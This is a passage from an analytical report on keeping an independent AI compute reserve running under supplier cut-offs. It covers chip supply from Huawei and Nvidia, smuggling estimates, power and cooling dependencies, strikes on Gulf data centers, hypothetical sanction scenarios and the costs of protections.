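Huawei is the most likely alternative supplier for a reserve that American companies refuse to supply. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power Huawei and Nvidia will each produce in 2026, measured in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's rated peak speed with an H100's.

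| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Time to produce as much computing power as the example reserve | About four days | About four hours |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, but that is still far more than one reserve needs. Its best chip, the Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast as the H100, and Epoch AI assumes it costs around $20,000. At that price, the owners could match the example reserve with about 20,000 chips for $400 million, not counting servers and buildings. The analysts need memory more than speed. Huawei's older Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes, so 25 of them would have as much memory as the analysts' 40 H100s and could hold Kimi K3.

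Chinese chips also work at scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, eight times the example reserve. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, says in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones.

Huawei's chips can't run CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a reserve that added them to its Nvidia chips would have to maintain two sets of programs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

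China's supply of AI chips also depends partly on foreign components. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the Ascend chips Huawei produces in 2026 contain foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and it expects the stockpile to run out that year. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made memory, its output could remain around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

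Making better processors is also difficult without EUV machines, which Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce until after 2030. SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Huawei could make its processors larger to compensate, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 45 percent of 400-square-millimeter pieces would be free of defects, compared with 26 percent of 665-square-millimeter ones. This is probably why Huawei switched from the larger size to the smaller one for its latest generation.

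The biggest obstacle for a reserve may be political, because Beijing would have to let Huawei export chips that Chinese companies badly want. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, forecasts that China's shortage will get worse. A single reserve needs only about 1 percent of Huawei's yearly output, so Beijing might make an exception to embarrass an entrencher in Washington. China would then become a supplier state and could demand something in return. The owners would also have to accept a legal risk, since the US has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips may break US export law.

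Opponents of an entrencher in Beijing could not rely on Huawei for chips, but they could still buy from Nvidia as long as the US government let them.

### How much gets through a ban

Some new chips get through a ban. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 66 times the example reserve.

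C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found traces of this trade in public records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are tiny compared with Epoch AI's estimate, but C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named.

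The example reserve might need up to 900 replacement GPUs a year, which is a small order for this trade. But China's smugglers have had wealthy buyers and a government with little interest in stopping them. An exiled party could plausibly buy enough chips to replace failures, but probably not enough to keep up with the rest of the world.

### The reserve's shrinking share

If a reserve gets no new chips while everyone else keeps buying, its share of the world's AI computing power falls even if none of its hardware breaks:

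share after *t* years = starting share ÷ *g*^*t*

Here *g* is the factor by which the world's total grows each year. If the total doubled yearly, a reserve that began as 1 percent of the total would be 1 ÷ 2³ ≈ 0.13 percent of it after three years.

The total is growing faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Sales of new capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

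| Yearly growth of the world's total | Share after 1 year | Share after 2 years | Share after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.13% |
| 2.6-fold (computing capacity) | 0.38% | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| 4.6-fold (capacity for running agents) | 0.22% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

A chip reserve's share of world computing power would shrink much faster from growth elsewhere than from chip failures. At the pessimistic failure rate of 9 percent a year, the reserve would lose about a quarter of its chips in three years. If computing power elsewhere kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the reserve's share would fall by 94 percent over the same period, but nobody knows whether growth will stay that fast.

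One percent of the world's AI computing power is also far more than most opposition groups could afford. Nvidia's output in 2026 alone is 23 million H100-equivalents, so 1 percent of the world's total would be at least 230,000, or 23 times the example reserve. The reserve has less than 0.05 percent of the total, and its share would fall below 0.003 percent after three years if the total grew 2.6-fold each year.

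The reserve could become more useful even as its share shrinks. If algorithms keep halving the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months, the same work would need about 1/23 as much computing after three years. As long as developers kept releasing better open models, the owners could, for example, offer a better translation service in 2029 than in 2026 on the same servers.

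Their rivals would also benefit from the better algorithms, and would have far more chips to run them on. The shrinking share therefore matters most in direct contests. For example, a reserve might be outmatched if it had to find the security holes in its own network before the entrencher's AI did, although defenders can concentrate on a few systems they know well.

How fast the reserve's share falls also depends on where in the supply chain the entrencher acts. The share would fall quickly if the US government banned sales only to that reserve, because the rest of the world would keep adding chips. It would fall much more slowly if the Dutch government shut down every EUV machine, because everyone, including the entrencher, would run out of new chips.

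## Electricity, cooling and network connections

A reserve that never receives another chip still needs electricity and cooling to run. The equipment that provides them comes from more countries than GPUs do, and most of it is older technology that independent mechanics understand. However, some of it has its own internet connection, and some takes years to replace.

### From the grid to the chip

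Electricity reaches a large data center at thousands or tens of thousands of volts, and transformers lower the voltage. Between the grid and the servers is an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which consists of batteries and control electronics. If the grid fails, the batteries take over almost instantly and typically last five or ten minutes, while diesel generators usually start within a minute. The cooling system needs backup power too, because a room full of busy GPUs can overheat within minutes.

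| Equipment | Main suppliers | If the maker refused to help |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Hitachi Energy (Switzerland), Siemens Energy (Germany), GE Vernova (US), HD Hyundai Electric (South Korea), many Chinese companies | Usually no effect for years, but a replacement may be slow |
| UPS and batteries | Schneider Electric (France), Eaton, Vertiv (US), Huawei (China); most lithium cells come from China | Staff can bypass a broken UPS but lose protection against sudden outages |
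| Diesel generators | Caterpillar, Cummins (US), Rolls-Royce (UK, with German factories) | Independent mechanics can do most repairs |
| Chillers | Carrier, Trane (US), Daikin (Japan) | Local technicians can do much of the work, though compressors and control boards are harder to replace |
| Gas turbines in the host state's power plants | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi (Japan) | Plants run until they need specialized parts |
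| Solar inverters on the host state's grid | Huawei, Sungrow (China), SMA (Germany) | They keep running without updates |

The climate affects how much power a reserve needs. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak draw of an eight-GPU H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, so the example reserve's 1,250 servers could draw 12.75 megawatts. A total of 14 megawatts leaves about 10 percent extra for cooling and electrical losses, which is realistic for an efficient building in a cool country such as Norway. Syed and colleagues assume 80 percent extra for ordinary facilities in hot climates, which would bring the total to 23 megawatts.

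Many data centers in hot places cool their servers by evaporating water, which saves electricity. Syed and colleagues give a range of 1.8 to 3 liters per kilowatt-hour, at which the example reserve would use between 550,000 and 920,000 liters a day. In the United Arab Emirates, where desalination provides 42 percent of drinking water, a reserve cooled this way would depend on the water system as well as the grid. In their model, immersion cooling, which submerges the servers in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, would cut water use by about 98 percent.

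The example reserve could avoid liquid cooling by putting two H100 servers in each rack, which would draw about 20 kilowatts. According to Cruzes, air cooling becomes impractical above roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia's newer racks draw more than 100 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, with pumps, pipes and fittings that fewer companies make.

### Long waits for transformers and turbines

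The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put average delivery times in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid. The cores require a special magnetic steel that only a few companies make, and workers do much of the assembly by hand.

Gas turbines can take even longer to get. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova had sold nearly all the large turbines it could build through 2028, and some buyers across the industry faced waits of up to seven years. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the world's large gas turbines.

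These delays matter more to the host state than to the reserve. A 14-megawatt site needs a transformer of about 20 megavolt-amperes, which is small for a grid transformer, and many companies make them. A spare might cost one or two million dollars, less than 1 percent of the reserve's price. The reserve needs no turbine of its own if the grid is working, but a host state that lost a large power plant might have to ration electricity for years.

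### Interference through a network connection

Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid carries. Most can connect to the internet so that their makers can update and troubleshoot them, and utilities usually put a firewall between the inverters and the internet. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two anonymous sources, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. One source said that experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Someone could use a hidden radio to bypass the firewall.

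Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined, and its sources did not name the manufacturers. The US Department of Energy said that manufacturers did not always document what their products could do, but undocumented functions might not be malicious. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of smearing China's infrastructure achievements. Cellular radios are also a cheap, ordinary way to monitor equipment, so finding one is only weak evidence of planned sabotage.

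The evidence that inverters can be disabled remotely is stronger. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere, and displayed a message that their use was not allowed in that country. Three people told Reuters that the shutdown had come from China, though Reuters could not establish how many units were affected. The shutdown led to a commercial dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American company that sells Deye-made inverters under its own brand. Deye blamed unauthorized sales of units that lacked American certification.

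The Deye case looks more like a company protecting its sales territories than a state attacking a grid. But it is a working example of region locking, which so far is only a proposal for AI chips. Lithuania's parliament had already passed a law that same month to keep Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations.

If an entrencher in Beijing switched off enough inverters to cause a blackout in the host state, the reserve would switch to its batteries and generators, as in any other blackout. Its uninterruptible power supplies (UPS units) may be a more direct weakness. In March 2022 the security company Armis published three flaws in a popular line of UPS units made by APC, part of Schneider Electric, and showed that attackers could take over the devices remotely and physically damage them. US officials warned that month that attackers were getting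 into internet-connected UPS units, often through unchanged default passwords.

The owners can remove most of this danger by disconnecting the equipment from outside networks. A UPS, generator or chiller can run without contacting its maker, and staff can read its display on site. The owners would still need to search the cabinets for hidden radios, but that is much easier than searching for a hidden circuit among the billions of transistors in a GPU.

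### Turbines whose makers refused to service them

In 2017 the German company Siemens confirmed that four gas turbines it had sold for a power plant in southern Russia had gone to Crimea, in breach of the contract and despite EU sanctions. Siemens refused to help install or service them. This delayed the project, but Russian specialists got the turbines running, and Crimea's two new plants reached their full output of about 940 megawatts in March 2019. Russia had the advantage of a large power industry and engineers who knew similar machines.

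The Nord Stream dispute of 2022 shows how a repair can give a third country power over a machine. Siemens Energy had sent a turbine from a Russian gas pipeline to Montreal for an overhaul, and Canadian sanctions then barred its return without Canada's permission. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, cut the pipeline's flow to 40 percent of capacity and blamed the missing turbine. The German government called this a pretext. Canada granted an exemption in July, but Gazprom refused to take the turbine back and later stopped the flow completely.

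The owners of a reserve should therefore arrange for repairs on site or inside the host state where possible. This is realistic for diesel engines and chillers, because hospitals, hotels and factories use similar equipment and support a local repair trade. The hardest parts to replace are probably electronic control boards, which may need the maker's software or a service password. The owners could stock a few spare boards and get the passwords while the maker is still cooperating.

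### How long the reserve could run on diesel

If the host state's grid failed, the example reserve would use

14 megawatts × 24 hours = 336 megawatt-hours a day

and, at 0.26 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour,

336,000 × 0.26 ≈ 87,000 liters a day

A data center that uses about 340,000 kilowatt-hours a day would need about 87,000 liters of diesel a day to run on generators, or about three large road tankers. At an assumed $1 a liter, the diesel would cost $87,000 a day, compared with about $34,000 for grid electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Getting the fuel delivered would be a bigger problem than paying for it. Data centers commonly store enough diesel for one to three days, and the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, sets a minimum of 12 hours.

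The owners could stretch the fuel by switching off servers. The table assumes a two-day tank of 175,000 liters.

| What keeps running | Power | Diesel per day | How long the tank lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full reserve | 14 megawatts | 87,000 liters | 2 days |
| 18 copies of Kimi K3, for about 36,000 users | 1 megawatt | 6,300 liters | 4 weeks |
| The analysts' five servers | 56 kilowatts | 350 liters | 500 days |

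A big generator runs badly at very low load, so the analysts would need a small one of their own. They would also need to treat or replace the diesel, which can deteriorate within a year. In a sunny country, they could instead use roughly 300 kilowatts of solar panels and a large battery. The inverters and battery cells would probably come from China.

Getting fuel from the tank to the engine can also be difficult. In 2012, flooding from Hurricane Sandy disabled the basement fuel pumps of a lower Manhattan building that housed a data center. Staff and customers kept the data center running by carrying diesel up 17 floors in buckets. Carrying fuel by hand could plausibly supply five servers, but not a 14-megawatt site.

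An energy exporter can cause a power shortage at a data center abroad by cutting off supplies. On January 1, 2025, Gazprom stopped sending gas to Moldova, citing unpaid debts. The breakaway region of Transnistria lost heating and had rolling blackouts. The rest of Moldova, which had bought most of its electricity from a Transnistrian power plant, had to buy it elsewhere at higher prices. The Baltic states ended a similar dependence that February by leaving a Moscow-controlled grid and joining the European one. An entrencher in Moscow has no leverage over Nvidia but could still disrupt a reserve in a country that relied on Russian energy.

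### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The Gulf states have money, land and plentiful energy, but data centers there have come under military attack. On March 1, 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from fighting the fires (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*, Associated Press).

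AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centers within 100 kilometers of one another, so that if one fails, the others can take over. This protects well against a fire or a broken transformer, but an attack can disable several zones at once. The March strikes took two of the UAE's three zones offline. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which shut down the whole region (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

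In September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. It had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

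Iran was retaliating against states that host American forces, not targeting an opposition group's computers. But its strikes are strong evidence that a hostile state can put data centers out of use for months without controlling any part of the chip supply. Chan notes that the guards, fences and cameras at AWS sites protect against intruders rather than missiles.

### The UAE's plans for its AI campus

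The UAE is building a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American companies. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Because the campus relies on American chips and partners, it would be a poor refuge from someone entrenching their power in Washington. It is also within range of Iranian missiles.

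In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the campus, whose exact location was not public at the time. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

Reuters' sources said that the UAE would probably replace the single campus with data centers across the country, some possibly underground or inside mountains. Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was progressing as planned. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that the strikes did not end the region's ambitions and that Iran failed in its aim. The UAE's decision to keep building supports this, although the redesign suggests that Iran did change how the UAE builds.

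Dividing the example reserve among several sites would suit public service better than training. If the owners used ten sites of 125 servers, each site could run 25 copies of Kimi K3, and a strike on one site would remove a tenth of the public service. Training would be slower even without an attack, because links between sites are slower than those inside one building. More sites would also need more guards, generators and technicians.

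### Undersea cables

Undersea cables carry about 99 percent of the world's internet traffic, according to Dawn's *Hormuz digital chokepoint* (2026), a Reuters report. Cables through the Strait of Hormuz lie close together because companies laid them all on the Omani side to avoid Iranian waters, according to Mauldin's *Navigating Hostile Waters* (2026). In October, officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack Gulf cables and delay their repair if the war resumed. The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) also reports that Iran had threatened data centers and AI facilities linked to the United States.

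Cable repairs could take months. A repair ship needs a permit to enter a country's waters and has to hold its position while it works, which makes it an easy target. The world has fewer than 20 ships that do only repairs, according to Scientific American, and in March only one repair ship was inside the Gulf. Mauldin found that repairs took six months after a 2024 incident in the Red Sea and five months after another in 2025, and one cable was still out of service in March 2026.

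New cables are also late. In March, the French cable maker Alcatel Submarine Networks stopped work in the Gulf on an extension of the 45,000-kilometer 2Africa cable, leaving the extension unfinished near the shore, according to The Maritime Executive's *Why network engineers are worried if Strait of Hormuz crisis persists*. Fortune's *The Gulf AI boom is driving the race* (2026) describes an overland route that would cross the Arabian Peninsula and avoid both the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz.

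The danger varies within the region. Most of the UAE's cables come ashore at Fujairah, outside the strait, and most of Saudi Arabia's come ashore on the Red Sea. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar have overland connections through Saudi Arabia, but Mauldin warns that overland routes may not be able to carry all the traffic if the Gulf cables fail.

A text service could run on a small part of a country's normal network capacity. If each of the example reserve's 25,000 simultaneous conversations used one kilobyte a second, a generous allowance for plain text, the total would be 200 megabits a second, about as much as a good home fiber connection carries. A group of satellite terminals could carry this much, though satellites can't replace the cables for a whole country. However, the largest satellite network, Starlink, belongs to the American company SpaceX, so using it would give an entrencher in Washington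 another service to cut off. The analysts could work without any outside connection if they had the documents and the model on site.

### What AI shares with other industries

Most of these dependencies are common to modern industry. A Norwegian hospital, bank or fish-processing plant also needs transformers, diesel, refrigeration and fiber. The Gulf war raised energy costs for everyone. The Next Web reports that Brent crude rose from about $72 a barrel to nearly $120 at its peak.

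A reserve shares these dependences with the rest of the host country, which gives it some protection because the host state already has reasons to keep repair crews, fuel stocks and spare transformers. An entrencher that blacked out a country to stop one data center would harm millions of other people and risk retaliation. It could reduce that harm and risk by pressing a fuel company or electricity supplier to drop the reserve as a customer. The reserve would then need the host state to order the company to keep supplying it.

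During AI training, thousands of GPUs work and pause together, so their power use can rise and fall by megawatts in a fraction of a second. A large grid can usually absorb these swings from a 14-megawatt site, but diesel generators alone may not, so the owners would need batteries or software to smooth the swings. Dense racks of newer chips also rely on specialized liquid cooling, which a local refrigeration company may not know how to repair.

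Size can also make dependence on electricity a problem specific to AI. At full capacity, the UAE campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country currently does, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). No hospital or bank strains a grid that much. The example reserve would use less than 0.3 percent as much power as the campus, so most host states could easily supply it in normal times. In a severe fuel shortage, though, officials would probably send diesel to hospitals and water pumps before a foreign opposition group's data center.

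## Three cut-offs worked through, and how a reserve could withstand them

No government is known to have tried to shut down a reserve like the one in the example. The three cases here are hypothetical, and every entry in their timelines is inferred from the precedents and failure rates already described. In each case, the entrencher acts without warning and nobody attacks the building.

### Rented from an American cloud

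An entrencher controls the US government. An exiled party rents all 10,000 of its GPUs from an American cloud company, which runs them in Sweden. The US Treasury then puts the party on a sanctions list.

The company would probably close the account that day. Anthropic took less than five hours to obey an order that it disputed and that affected a product with hundreds of millions of users. This order would affect only one customer. According to Christakis, companies in this position tend to stop the service before they settle the legal questions, as Microsoft did with Nayara.

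| Time since the order | A few analysts | Public service | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | Down | Down | Down |
| A month | Working again, if the party had its own copy of the model | Down, or very small | Down |
| A year | Working | Perhaps tens of thousands of users | Adapting existing models only |
| Five years | Working | Depends on what hardware the party could buy | Probably nothing near the frontier |

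The analysts could recover fastest because they need so little hardware. Five servers can hold Kimi K3, although Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run it, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Eight H100 servers would meet that recommendation and cost about $2.4 million at $300,000 each.

Replacing the public service would be harder. *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (Meyers, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market, and that European companies' share has halved since 2017. When the European Commission recently sought "sovereign" cloud services, no European company could offer them without hardware under non-European control. A European cloud that accepted the party as a customer would therefore risk its own supply of American chips. It might rent out 90 servers, enough for about 36,000 users,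 but it would probably refuse to rent out 1,250.

Sweden could also seize the data center. The party's encrypted disks would stay locked, but the GPUs would be undamaged. However, Amazon and some other cloud companies put their own control hardware in their servers, and it might not start software the company had not approved. Getting the servers to run without the company could take months or fail, and there is no precedent.

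### Owned by the host state, offline and stocked with spares

Now suppose the same entrencher faces a reserve that the Norwegian government owns and lets the exiled party use. Norwegian technicians run it. The GPUs have no route to the internet, and the public reaches the models through a few separate servers that pass on only text. The storeroom holds 1,000 spare GPUs.

| Time since the order | A few analysts | Public service | Training |
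|---|---|---|---|
| A day | Working | Working | Working |
| A month | Working | Working | Working |
| A year | Working | Full size, but with unfixed security flaws | One run of 10^26 operations finished |
| Five years | Working, though new models may need conversion | About 350,000 to 500,000 users, if no attack has shut it down | About 290 to 410 days per run, and far behind the frontier |

The ranges in the last row come from the two failure rates used earlier. At 2 percent a year, the reserve would lose 200 GPUs a year, so its spares would last five years. At 9 percent, it would lose 900 a year and run out of spares after about 13 months. Over the remaining 3.9 years, the share still working would fall to e^(−0.09 × 3.9), or about 70 percent. That would leave roughly 7,050 GPUs, enough for 176 copies of Kimi K3.

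The entrencher could still declare that Norway had broken US rules by letting a foreign party use the chips. General Prohibition Ten would then apply to anyone who knowingly used or serviced the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security currently says its May 2026 guidance doesn't require "bona fide" data center operators to stop. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the bureau has not defined "bona fide", so the entrencher could decide that the Norwegian operator did not qualify.

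Such a decision would frighten foreign suppliers, but the technicians could keep working without them, though they might have to give up traveling to the United States. The entrencher's best remaining options would probably be to hack the public service or pressure the Norwegian government.

### American chips with Chinese power equipment

In this case the entrencher controls China, and the reserve is in Spain. The reserve has Nvidia GPUs, but its transformer, batteries and uninterruptible power supplies (UPS units) are Chinese. The entrencher orders the Chinese manufacturers to stop supplying parts and to send a damaging command to any UPS still connected to them.

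| Time since the order | A few analysts | Public service | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | Working, perhaps after an outage of some hours | Working, perhaps after an outage of some hours | Restarting from the last save |
| A month | Working | Working, but a power cut would interrupt it | Working, but a power cut would stop the run |
| A year | Working | Working with another maker's UPS units | Working with another maker's UPS units |
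| Five years | Working, without new Chinese models | Working and able to grow | Working, with newer chips |

If the owners had disconnected the UPS units from outside networks, the first day would probably pass without an outage. If they hadn't, technicians could bypass the damaged units and feed the servers directly from the grid. Replacements would cost about $4 million, assuming $300 per kilowatt. The owners could use lead-acid batteries, an older type that many countries make, instead of Chinese lithium ones. The transformer would keep working, since its daily operation doesn't depend on its maker.

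Losing access to Chinese models might hurt more. The reserve could keep Kimi K3 but might never get its successors, and would have to rely on open models from other countries. China could also slow the world's production of new chips by restricting mineral exports, although that would hurt many countries with no connection to the reserve.

The five-year entries depend on Washington continuing to sell chips to the reserve. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes how Washington and Beijing each suspended export controls as part of a truce in November 2025. An entrencher in Beijing might ask Washington to end the reserve's chip supply as part of a similar deal. No such request is known, but Washington would give up very little by agreeing.

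### What denial costs the entrencher

Losing one reserve as a customer would cost a supplier state almost nothing, because Nvidia now takes in $300 million about every seven hours. The company has also managed without most of its sales to a large country. The Decoder reports that US restrictions on exports to China cost Nvidia $2.5 billion in sales and a $4.5 billion write-down in one quarter of 2025, yet its revenue that quarter was a record $44.1 billion. By mid-2026 quarterly revenue had more than doubled, to $96.2 billion, and Nvidia assumed no data center computing sales to China in its forecast for the next quarter. The AI boom has kept demand for its products high, and a company with weaker demand would have suffered more.

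Lost trust could do more damage in the long run. An opinion article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. But Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that European companies have resisted pressure to buy local technology, warning that isolation leads to inefficiency. Spending also suggests that change will be slow. Meyers compares the Commission's €180 million purchase of sovereign cloud services with the €10.8 billion or more that EU governments have committed to the big American providers, and concludes that a hostile US administration has little need to consider Europe's response.

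China is the best evidence that denying a country chips encourages it to use substitutes. Jensen Huang says that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls. The research firm Bernstein put its share at about 40 percent in 2025 and predicted 8 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The share has fallen more slowly than that, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which cites figures from IDC, another research firm. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Export controls were only part of the reason. Beijing was also encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, even after Washington agreed to sell them better American ones.

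A host state such as Norway has no equivalent of Huawei, and building an alternative with other countries could take longer than the reserve's hardware lasts. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS. Europe built Galileo because it could not be sure that its American ally would never deny it the GPS signal, but Galileo began service only in 2016, after more than a decade of work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will eventually get around any single point of control. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a restriction that fails slowly can still do real harm for months or years.

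Retaliation can be faster and more effective than substitution. The Wire China (2025) reports that Beijing's rare earth restrictions forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls. Even after that truce, in June 2026, China put ten American companies on its export control list and barred 46 from government contracts, according to the South China Morning Post. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that in November China extended a pause on curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and other manufacturers use, while it waited to see how Washington would enforce its new chip rules.

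China was defending its own companies in these disputes. A government is much less likely to risk a trade war over a foreign party's computers. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's machines to protect a reserve on its own territory, but the United States could respond by withholding the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego. Norway has no comparable chokepoint. Sweden could at least ask the European Union to retaliate under its 2023 law against economic coercion, but that law does not cover Norway.

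Washington can also get some orders obeyed more easily than others. To close a cloud account, it needs only one American company to comply. To keep a reserve from buying any new chips, it would also have to deter Huawei, smugglers and second-hand dealers, many of them in countries that might not help. Orders to companies could not stop the stocked Norwegian reserve, because its technicians no longer need anything from those companies to keep the machines running.

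An ordinary government may back down when its own companies and allies complain, as Washington did within three weeks in June 2026. An entrencher who expects to lose power, or go to prison, if the opposition succeeds would probably accept much larger losses. Even an entrencher may have a limit, because most rulers need support from some wealthy business owners, who would not want to lose foreign customers indefinitely.

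### When a threat is enough

An entrencher avoids most of these losses if the host state closes the reserve in response to a threat. The supplier keeps its customers, and other countries have less reason to look for alternatives. China may benefit in this way from having suspended its rare earth controls instead of enforcing them. Quartz's *There's a fragile trade war truce* suggests that the pause could make Western governments less eager to pay for new mines. Australia's most advanced project will open in 2030 at the earliest.

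In November 2018 SWIFT, the bank messaging company, cut off several Iranian banks while the US government was threatening to penalize foreign companies that dealt with Iran. The threat worked even though SWIFT is Belgian and the EU publicly regretted its decision.

An entrencher can also threaten things that have nothing to do with AI. In 2025 Chinese export licensing delayed rare earth deliveries to Europe and forced some companies to halt production. The Swedish National China Centre (2025) thinks the delays might have been meant to warn the EU against imposing further economic restrictions on China or coordinating trade measures with Washington. In the Spanish case, Beijing might gain more by threatening Spanish carmakers than by interfering with the reserve's batteries.

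A simple calculation shows why a host state might give way. If it considered only money, it would close the reserve when

*p* × *L* > *V*

where *p* is the chance that the entrencher would carry out the threat, *L* is the host state's loss if that happened, and *V* is what the reserve is worth to it. Suppose that the reserve is worth $400 million to Norway and that losing American cloud services would cost the country $20 billion. Norway would then have reason to give way if it put the chance above 2 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and governments also care about their laws, their pride and the danger that one concession will lead to further demands.

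Threats put the entrencher at a disadvantage by giving the owners time to prepare. A month's warning might be enough to copy every model and program, install pending updates and buy more spares. As with GPS, a threat can also drive other countries to build alternatives even if nobody carries it out.

### What each protection costs

The costs below are rough calculations for the example reserve, based on prices given earlier and a few assumptions.

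| Protection | Approximate cost | Danger it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning instead of renting | $300 million to $500 million, compared with $184 million a year in rent | A closed cloud account | The owners must find their own staff and parts |
| Running offline | Mostly staff time | Remote commands and online license checks | Later security fixes |
| A second chipmaker | $80 million for enough Huawei chips to match 2,000 H100s | One maker's refusal to sell, or a defect in its chips | Two sets of software and spares |
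| 1,000 spare GPUs | At most $30 million to $50 million | Attrition, for one to five years | The spares age too |
| Twenty local technicians | $3 million a year, at $150,000 each | Withdrawal of the maker's engineers | The entrencher can put pressure on them |
| A second host state | Another team and building | One government giving way | Slower training |
| Eight separate servers | $2.4 million | Losing every use at once | Enough for only a small group |

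Buying a reserve would cost less than renting one after about two to three years, leaving out staff and repairs. The rental figure assumes the December 2025 price of about $2.10 per GPU per hour, and grid electricity for an owned reserve would cost about $12 million a year. But ownership doesn't protect access to closed models. ICLE, an American law and economics research center, points out that no ownership rule or requirement for European staff would have kept Fable 5 available in Europe.

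The choice of a second chipmaker depends on who the entrencher is. AMD's chips would protect the reserve against a defect in Nvidia's, but both companies have to obey the US government. Huawei's chips would protect the reserve against the US government but give the Chinese government some leverage.

A second host state helps most if it has different weaknesses from the first. If two governments each had a 30 percent chance of giving way and decided independently, the chance of both giving way would be 9 percent. If both countries relied on American clouds, they might give way together, and the figure could be much closer to 30 percent. Richardson and colleagues found large data center investments with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. These places are worth considering, although Taiwan depends on the United States for its defense.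 They also found that 12 percent of all projects in their sample had suffered setbacks such as delays or cancellations. At that rate, the chance of a setback at one or both of two sites would be about 23 percent.

For a group with little money, the eight separate servers are probably the best protection. They cost less than 1 percent of the reserve's price and could preserve the analysts' work even if the main site closed. They would be most useful in another country, with their own copy of the model and an administrator who didn't depend on the main site.

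### Protections that conflict

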